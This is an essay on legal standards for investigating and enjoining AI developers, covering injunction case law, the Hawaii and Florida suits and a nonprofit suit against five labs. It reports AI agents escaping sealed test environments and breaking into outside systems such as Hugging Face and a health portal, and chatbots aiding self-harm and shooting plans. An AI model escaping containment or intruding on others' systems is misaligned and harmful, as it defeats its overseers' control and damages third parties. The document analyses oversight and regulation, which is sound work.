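Other evaluators have closer commercial ties. Anthropic will pay Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already runs a joint business group, to act as an embedded evaluator. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. An agency could reduce the problem by paying the evaluator itself and obtaining access in its own name, so the company couldn't punish an unwelcome finding by withdrawing access. The FTC will find this harder to arrange with METR while investigating it.

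### Signs that an inquiry has become a pretext

An inquiry may have become a pretext if officials ask for records unrelated to how they fear a catastrophe would happen. An official worried about AI agents escaping has no obvious need for records of a company's political donations or its conversations with journalists. It is also a bad sign if officials change the subject each time the company answers, particularly if they never acknowledge that an earlier answer was reassuring. Other signs are that they refuse a narrower set of records that would settle the question, or ignore the same failure at a company they like.

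None of this is conclusive. Investigators sometimes change direction because they find something new, and a small office may be unable to examine every developer at once. The best test is whether officials follow the rules they wrote at the start. If the conditions for closing the inquiry are met but it continues, they should have to explain why to someone outside the office.

Officials can also use an inquiry as a pretext for doing nothing. An attorney general can announce an investigation after a frightening incident, gain publicity and never read the documents. Meanwhile, the company can refuse to answer questions because an investigation is under way. A review date helps with this too, because officials must then disclose whether they have learned anything.

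## What courts and agencies demand before restricting an activity

An attorney general who wants to stop a developer's research usually needs a court order, called an injunction. American judges have sometimes upheld restrictions when harm was less likely than not, but mostly under statutes written to prevent danger, and for substances that had already hurt people. No American statute of that kind covers the training of AI models, so officials who want to halt it must rely on the ordinary rules for injunctions, which usually require showing that harm is likely.

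### When graver harm needs less proof

The Reserve Mining Company processed iron ore in Minnesota and dumped about 67,000 tons of waste rock into Lake Superior every day. In 1973 scientists found fibres resembling asbestos in the drinking water of Duluth, a city on the lake. Doctors knew that workers who breathed in asbestos often developed cancer, but nobody knew whether drinking small amounts was dangerous. Researchers who examined tissue from dead Duluth residents found no build-up of fibres. A federal trial judge nevertheless shut the plant, which employed about 3,000 people, in April 1974. An appeals court let it reopen two days later.

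In *Reserve Mining Co. v. EPA* (1975), the appeals court conceded that it couldn't say the company's dumping of waste in Lake Superior was more likely than not to harm people. The evidence supported only a "reasonable medical concern for the public health". That was enough, because federal law let the government act against water pollution that was "endangering" people's health, and the judges read that word to include potential harm. The trial judge had ordered the plant closed, but the appeals court gave the company a reasonable time to start putting its waste on land instead. The company stopped dumping in the lake in 1980.

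In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), a manufacturer of lead additives challenged an Environmental Protection Agency order that refiners reduce the lead in petrol. The manufacturer argued that the agency first had to prove that lead from exhausts had harmed someone. The D.C. Circuit upheld the order by five votes to four. Judge J. Skelly Wright reasoned that danger depends on both probability and severity, so a small chance of great harm can justify a rule just as a large chance of lesser harm can. He also let the agency rely on incomplete data and theoretical projections. Average blood lead levels in Americans fell by more than a third between 1976 and 1980, which suggests the agency was right about lead from exhausts.

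People who fear an AI catastrophe are likely to cite Wright's reasoning in *Ethyl*, which is close to the expected-value calculation, but their case differs in two ways. Asbestos and lead had already poisoned people at high doses, and the disputes were about lower doses, whereas no AI system has caused a catastrophe. The judges in *Ethyl* were also reviewing a decision by an agency that Congress had told to regulate fuel. A judge asked to halt AI research has no expert agency's decision to review and must settle the technical dispute himself.

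The Supreme Court was stricter in the Benzene case, *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980). The Occupational Safety and Health Administration had cut the limit on workers' exposure to benzene from 10 parts per million to 1. It knew that much higher exposures caused leukaemia, and it assumed that no level was safe. The Court struck down the new limit. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four of the five justices in the majority, held that the agency first had to show that the old limit left workers facing a "significant risk". He suggested that a one-in-a-thousand chance of death might well be significant, while one in a billion clearly would not be.

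The agency had to show that a significant risk was more likely than not to exist, but even a small chance of harm could count as significant. Stevens also let the agency use cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. The agency then estimated the number of deaths and adopted the same limit in 1987.

Some forecasts of AI disaster would pass Stevens's test on size alone. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress was slow. For an average person, that is at least a two-in-a-thousand chance of death (2% × 10%). If five developers shared the risk equally, each would account for four in ten thousand, which falls between Stevens's two examples. The quality of the estimate would probably be a bigger obstacle than its size, because an agency would have to support the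 number with substantial evidence, and a survey of opinions doesn't explain how the deaths would happen.

### When the harm must be likely

In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), environmental groups wanted to limit the Navy's use of sonar in training off southern California because it could injure whales and dolphins. The lower courts had imposed restrictions, partly because they held that a "possibility" of irreparable harm was enough when the plaintiffs had a strong case. The Supreme Court rejected that standard as too lenient. To get a preliminary injunction, which lasts until the trial, plaintiffs must show that they will probably win, that they will probably suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, that the balance of hardships favours them, and that the injunction would serve the public interest.

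The Navy had trained in those waters for 40 years without a documented sonar injury to a marine mammal. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg noted in her dissent that the Navy's own assessment had predicted about 170,000 disturbances of marine mammals. She thought a judge could accept a lower probability of harm when the rest of the case was very strong. The majority lifted the disputed restrictions mainly because it gave more weight to the Navy's need for realistic training.

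The justices set no percentage for "likely", but a 1% chance of disaster wouldn't qualify on any ordinary reading. A judge who followed *Winter* would probably refuse a $3 billion restriction that removed a 1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster, even though it would prevent an expected loss of $10 billion. The rule makes sense because a preliminary injunction restricts someone's freedom before the evidence has been tested at trial, and without a minimum probability anyone could win one by describing a large enough catastrophe.

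As in an FTC case, an official could rely on a smaller, more likely harm, but the order must then fit that harm. Evidence that a company's agents will probably steal private medical records could justify an order to seal its test environment, but it wouldn't justify stopping all the company's training.

Judges do restrict AI companies when a future harm is specific. In April 2026 a woman told a San Francisco court that her ex-boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her, had just left a mental health facility, and would use ChatGPT to harass her again. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026), Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked for about three weeks, until the court could consider a longer order. Both the person in danger and the person who posed the danger were known, and the order cost OpenAI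 almost nothing.

Nuisance law, which several plaintiffs have used against AI developers, may let courts give more weight to the severity of a harm. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court ordered a company to remove hazardous waste it had buried above an old coal mine, although nobody had yet been hurt. The majority thought serious harm was highly probable. One justice argued in a separate opinion that judges should accept a lower probability when the potential harm is devastating. His view is close to Wright's in *Ethyl*, but it was not the majority's reason for the order.

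### Remote disasters in court

Federal rules on environmental review once explicitly covered unlikely catastrophes. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the effects of major projects before approving them, but it doesn't forbid harmful projects. From 1978, a White House council required agencies to describe the worst case when they lacked important information. Critics complained that this led to endless speculation, and in 1986 the council narrowed the rule. Agencies still had to consider unlikely catastrophes, provided the analysis had "credible scientific evidence" behind it and was not "pure conjecture".

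The Council on Environmental Quality rescinded all its environmental-review rules effective 11 April 2025. The statute still requires agencies to consider "reasonably foreseeable" effects, but the council's rule on catastrophes no longer binds them. That rule would not have covered a private company that trained a model without federal money or approval. It remains useful as a standard for evidence because it sets no minimum probability and requires a believable account of how the disaster would happen. It suits a decision to investigate better than a decision to ban, since it only required agencies to study the danger.

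Environmental review once delayed an experiment over a speculative risk. University of California scientists planned to spray potato plants with genetically altered bacteria to protect them from frost, and activists feared that the bacteria would spread. In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), the D.C. Circuit held up the experiment because the National Institutes of Health had approved it without properly assessing that risk, but the judges refused to block all similar experiments. The scientists carried out theirs in 1987, and no disaster followed.

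The activists won without proving that a disaster was likely, because the agency had skipped a legally required study. A legislature could give judges a similar power over AI by requiring developers to complete a containment assessment before each kind of dangerous test. A judge could then pause a test until the developer had done the assessment, without having to predict a catastrophe.

Appeals courts have disagreed about whether an agency must study a disaster that someone else would have to cause. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to consider the environmental effects of a terrorist attack on a planned storage site for used fuel at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant in California. In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC* (2006), the Ninth Circuit found the refusal unreasonable because the commission had called an attack too speculative to analyse while putting great effort into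 protecting plants from one. The commission then did a study, concluded that the effects wouldn't be significant, and let the project go ahead.

Three years later the Third Circuit reached the opposite conclusion about the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey. The court held in *New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection v. NRC* (2009) that renewing a plant's licence doesn't cause a terrorist attack, because the terrorist's own decision comes in between. The judges added that the commission had already studied severe accidents, whose effects would be similar to those of an attack. The Supreme Court has never resolved the disagreement.

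The Third Circuit's reasoning, like the FTC's about Rytr, would help a developer whose model gave a terrorist instructions for a weapon much more than one whose own agents broke into a power company.

The suit over the Large Hadron Collider involved the largest feared disaster. In March 2008 Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho asked a federal court in Honolulu to stop work on the collider, which they feared would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. The judge dismissed the case without deciding whether the collider was dangerous, ruling that the United States' contribution of $531 million, less than a tenth of the cost, was too small to make it a major federal project. In 2010 the Ninth Circuit added that a speculative fear of future harm didn't entitle Wagner to sue. It also noted that the lack of an American environmental study wouldn't cause the Earth's destruction, because the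 United States didn't control the collider.

Eric Johnson, a law professor, argued in *The Black Hole Case* (2009) that judges shouldn't avoid such disputes merely because they can't follow the physics. They could examine whether the people who vouch for an experiment's safety have a stake in it, whether their institution discourages dissent, whether they could have made an ordinary mistake, and whether they have had to replace a safety argument that failed. Physicists had first thought the collider could not produce black holes. After new theories suggested that it might, they argued that any black holes would evaporate, and later that dense stars had survived similar collisions.

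Johnson's method would work well for cases involving AI developers. A judge could ask how often agents had escaped from a test environment the company had declared sealed, and whether its evaluators had other business with the company. Nobody needs to understand neural networks to answer these questions, but the answers show only how far to trust the company's assurances. A biased laboratory may still be running a harmless experiment, so Johnson's questions are more useful for deciding when a judge needs independent evidence than as a substitute for it.

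### The Hawaii suit

In May 2025 Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer who campaigns for AI safety, sued OpenAI in the same Honolulu court to keep its products out of Hawaii until the company could demonstrate comprehensive safety measures. He explains his reasons in Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, where he endorses a columnist's view that no level of government has a realistic plan for AI's risks.

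On 17 September 2025, Judge Jill Otake dismissed *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (No. 1:25-cv-00191) because Hunt lacked standing, the right to bring a case in federal court. A private person who wants an order against a future injury must show that the injury is "certainly impending", and she found his too speculative. He had written that AI "could" disrupt professional jobs and "may" misrepresent Hawaiian culture, and she emphasised those words. He also hadn't shown that he would suffer more than other residents, and his expertise in AI safety didn't give him a personal stake.

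Otake also doubted that the order would help, because other companies with comparable systems could keep operating in Hawaii if OpenAI left. Hunt replied that action against a major contributor to a problem is enough, citing *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), in which the Supreme Court let a state challenge federal inaction on greenhouse gases. Otake said that case was different because Congress had authorised such challenges.

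The judge let Hunt revise four of his five claims. He revised them and again asked for an immediate restraining order, and on 9 October she told OpenAI to respond, according to Mealey's *Judge Wants OpenAI’s Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025). Mealey's *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man’s Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (2025) reports that the company again argued that possible future harms are not an injury and that an order against it alone wouldn't prevent them.

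The dismissal is a weak precedent against state officials. An attorney general who enforces his own state's law in a state court doesn't have to show that he personally faces injury. Hunt's claims were also mostly about jobs, tourism and culture, and he filed them before agents broke into computers in 2026. Otake's doubt about whether the order would help is harder to answer, because it applies to any plan to stop one developer while its competitors continue.

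### Florida's request to halt OpenAI's development

On 28 September 2026, Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier asked a judge in Highlands County to stop OpenAI from developing any AI model without independent safeguards and outside approval. The request was part of the lawsuit he filed in June over ChatGPT's safety. According to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*, he also wanted the company to keep Florida's minors off ChatGPT, and to stop calling it safe and reliable, suggesting that it has human qualities, and prolonging conversations to hold users' attention. Blaze Media's *OpenAI called its chatbot an 'existential risk.'* (2026) describes the effect as a ban on new releases in Florida, which would be much narrower than the development ban WLRN lists.

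WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026) reports that OpenAI had moved the lawsuit to federal court and that the state asked in July for it to be returned to state court. The state evidently succeeded, since Uthmeier filed his September motion in the county court, so Florida's own test for an injunction now applies. Jimerson Firm's *The Four Things You Must Prove to Win an Injunction in Florida* (2026) says the party seeking one must show a substantial likelihood of winning, no adequate legal remedy such as damages, irreparable harm without the order, and a benefit to the public interest. The firm adds that such motions fail far more often because of weak evidence than because of weak legal arguments.

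Uthmeier has some advantages over a private plaintiff. Florida's Thirteenth Judicial Circuit Court explained in its *Order on Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment* that the attorney general can win an injunction against an unfair practice without proving that particular consumers lost money. But that court had a full record of the conduct of the company, which had signed up thousands of homeowners to 40-year agreements, while Uthmeier wants an order before trial. Another Florida court, in *Ware v. Polk County* (2005), presumed irreparable harm when a government was enforcing its police power, its general power to protect the public. This presumption would help Uthmeier most with conduct that Florida law clearly forbids, such as lying to customers, and no Florida statute clearly forbids training a new model.

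He also has to connect the harm to the remedy. According to Blaze Media, he alleges that ChatGPT gave advice on self-harm and dangerous drug combinations and helped with planning a mass shooting, but ChatGPT would stay on sale if OpenAI stopped developing new models. *Florida asks a court to stop OpenAI building new AI models* (Stan, 2026) reports that his evidence about development includes the Hugging Face attack, an attack on the RubyGems coding service, attempts on US government websites and access to an Australian health portal. He also cited an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. This evidence bears on how OpenAI tests its models, but it shows little about harm in Florida, and OpenAI is based in California.

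OpenAI had paused the training of its most capable models three days before Uthmeier filed his motion, and said it would resume only when it had more safeguards. The pause weakens the case for an emergency order because it makes harm in the next few weeks less likely, but OpenAI can end it at any time. Uthmeier could ask the judge for less than a halt, such as an order requiring the company to give notice and show its new safeguards before it resumes. The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

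Eight states sued OpenAI in October over harm to users. Hindustan Times reports that they have also asked courts to bar the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. The states would have trouble linking that order to their evidence, since a chatbot that encourages self-harm is a different danger from a model that redesigns itself. OpenAI might also be unable to meet the condition, because there is no accepted way to prove that a model shares human values.

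### The nonprofits' suit against five developers

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing or deploying new AI models. They sued under California's unfair-competition law, arguing that the companies' practices are a public nuisance. Suing all five partly answers the objection that stopped Hunt, because each company's main American rivals would have to stop too, though developers in China and elsewhere would not.

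The nonprofits had a good reason to avoid federal court. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports that they claim the companies' models forced them to divert resources from other planned work. In 2024 the US Supreme Court held in a case about an abortion drug that a group can't gain standing simply by spending money to oppose something. California's law requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property, but in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) the state's highest court counted staff time an organisation had spent responding to an insurer's policy as such a loss. So the nonprofits can probably get further than Hunt did if their records show what work they gave up.

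The nonprofits would still need to win on the merits. When California judges consider an order before trial, they weigh both the strength of the case and the harm to each side, so a strong case can make up for some uncertainty about the harm. If a government agency shows that it will probably win under a law that provides for injunctions, judges may also presume that the public stands to lose more than the defendant. The nonprofits can't use that presumption, though Bonta might benefit from it in his own suit.

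Money is another obstacle to an early order. A private plaintiff who wins a preliminary injunction in California normally has to post a bond to cover the defendant's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. Anthropic alone earned about $183 million a day in the third quarter of 2026. It would lose less than that under the order because it could keep selling its existing models, but delaying five companies' next models by a year could easily cost billions. Four charities couldn't guarantee such a sum, so they may have to wait for a trial while the research they consider so dangerous continues.

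### What a developer's own warnings prove

Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other nonprofit plaintiffs rely heavily on the companies' own words. They quote Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" and Elon Musk's comparison of AI development to "summoning the demon". They also cite a Google DeepMind paper on AI that could "permanently destroy humanity" and Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things will go "really, really badly". CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports the plaintiffs' claim that the companies know they cannot reliably control their systems.

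Courts generally let a plaintiff use a company's statements against it. A company's warnings about a danger can show that it knew of the danger, as in California's suit. The Diablo Canyon decision supports a similar argument, that a developer can't easily tell a judge the danger is fanciful if it warns investors about catastrophic risk and spends heavily on containment.

Warnings are much weaker evidence that a disaster is likely. Altman made his remark before any of the models in dispute existed. Amodei's 25% has no deadline, and "really, really badly" could describe many outcomes. If it meant a 25% chance of catastrophe within 20 years, with the risk spread evenly, that would be about 1.4% a year, or 2.8% over the two years before a trial. If five developers shared that risk equally, each would account for roughly 0.6%. On these assumptions, a judge could accept Amodei's estimate and still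 find that a catastrophe before trial was unlikely.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have disputed in the Hawaii case that AI carries risks, and it still won. In *Winter*, the Navy itself had predicted a great many disturbances of marine mammals, but the majority still lifted the restrictions. In both cases, a party could acknowledge a danger without conceding everything an injunction requires.

Anthropic's warning that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophe may help the nonprofits more than the famous quotations, because damages would be an inadequate remedy if nobody could compensate the victims. The nonprofits cite the version Anthropic filed on 10 November, two days before they sued.

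Altman had supported a slower pace for the whole industry. Uthmeier wrote that the defendants had publicly endorsed the injunction and "asked the government to tie them to the mast", as quoted in Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*. But an executive can consistently favour a rule for everyone and oppose an order against his company alone, just as a factory owner can support pollution limits without wanting to be the only one bound by them. OpenAI's reply to the motion also called for industry-wide policies.

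### Whether small intrusions make a disaster likely

Past incidents are the strongest evidence in the AI cases, but federal courts are cautious about treating an earlier injury as proof of a later one. Los Angeles police officers choked Adolph Lyons during a traffic stop. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), the Supreme Court let him seek damages but not an order against chokeholds, because he couldn't show that officers would probably choke him again. Hugging Face could have the same difficulty if it asked a federal judge to stop OpenAI's testing. It would need evidence that AI agents were likely to attack it again, such as an unrepaired fault or continuing attempts to break in.

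Many repeated incidents make another one easier to predict, but they don't necessarily make a catastrophe likely. Suppose investigators find that agents escape in one test run out of 10,000, and the company plans 40,000 more runs before the trial. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one further escape is:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^40,000 ≈ 98%

Another escape is therefore almost certain. But if one escape in 1,000 caused irreparable harm, the chance of such harm before the trial would be only about 0.4%. That chance would exceed 50% only if more than about 17% of escapes caused such harm.

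An investigation into escaped agents should therefore measure how often they escape and how much damage they can do afterwards. Officials have better evidence about how often agents escape. To study the damage, they could release agents into a sealed copy of a hospital's network, for example, and record whether the agents reach systems that keep patients alive. If they often did, past break-ins would be far more persuasive evidence that escaped agents could cause mass casualties. If the agents usually stopped at files unrelated to patients, a judge would have little reason to draw that conclusion.

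### What investigators would have to find

| Test | Probability required | A finding that would help to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Endangerment (*Reserve Mining*, *Ethyl*) | Can be below 50% if the harm is grave | Independent scientists can show how a current model would cause mass harm |
| Significant risk (Benzene) | Can be small, but needs substantial evidence | Measured rates of escape and damage that support a numerical estimate |
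| Federal preliminary injunction (*Winter*) | Likely | An unrepaired fault will probably let agents do permanent damage before trial |
| Florida temporary injunction | Irreparable harm, which the court may presume for a government | Training new models threatens people in Florida, and the company has misled them about it |
| California preliminary injunction | Weighed with the strength of the case | Managers knew that their test environment leaked and continued without repairing it |
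| Federal standing for a private plaintiff | Certainly impending, or a sufficient likelihood | Agents are still trying to enter the plaintiff's own systems |
| Former rule on environmental review | No minimum, but not pure conjecture | Testers have reproduced each important step towards the disaster |

Applying the first two tests to AI would require a statute as well as evidence, because judges applied them under laws that gave officials power over pollution, fuel and workplaces. An investigation can't give officials similar power over AI, though its findings might persuade legislators to do so.

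Investigators should also look for facts that weaken the case for an order, such as a repaired fault, which makes further harm less likely, or a good backup safeguard, which makes an escape less dangerous. If a company can show both, a judge would probably refuse to stop its tests even if its earlier conduct was reckless. The company might still owe penalties for that conduct.

Officials should also compare remedies, because a judge will want to know why a less restrictive one wouldn't work. Suppose a developer runs 20 kinds of cyber test, and agents have escaped only from the three that use a shared software store. Stopping those three until outside testers have tried and failed to break out would prevent the demonstrated harm and leave the other 17 running. To justify stopping all 20, officials would need evidence that agents could escape from the other 17 by another route.

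Weapons uplift is the hardest case for investigators, who would have to rely on controlled tests of whether a model helps people complete dangerous laboratory steps. The 2025 trial with 153 novices found no significant benefit from AI. If a larger trial found a substantial benefit, it could support an order to keep the tested model from the public or to restore safeguards the company had removed. It would be weaker support for an order against training, because a trained model doesn't help a terrorist if nobody can steal or misuse it.

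If investigators learn that a dangerous test is about to start, they can ask for a temporary restraining order, which lasts only until the judge can hear more evidence. They would still have to show an immediate threat, but delaying one test for two weeks is far less disruptive than halting a company's research for two years. The company could use those weeks to prove its safeguards work.
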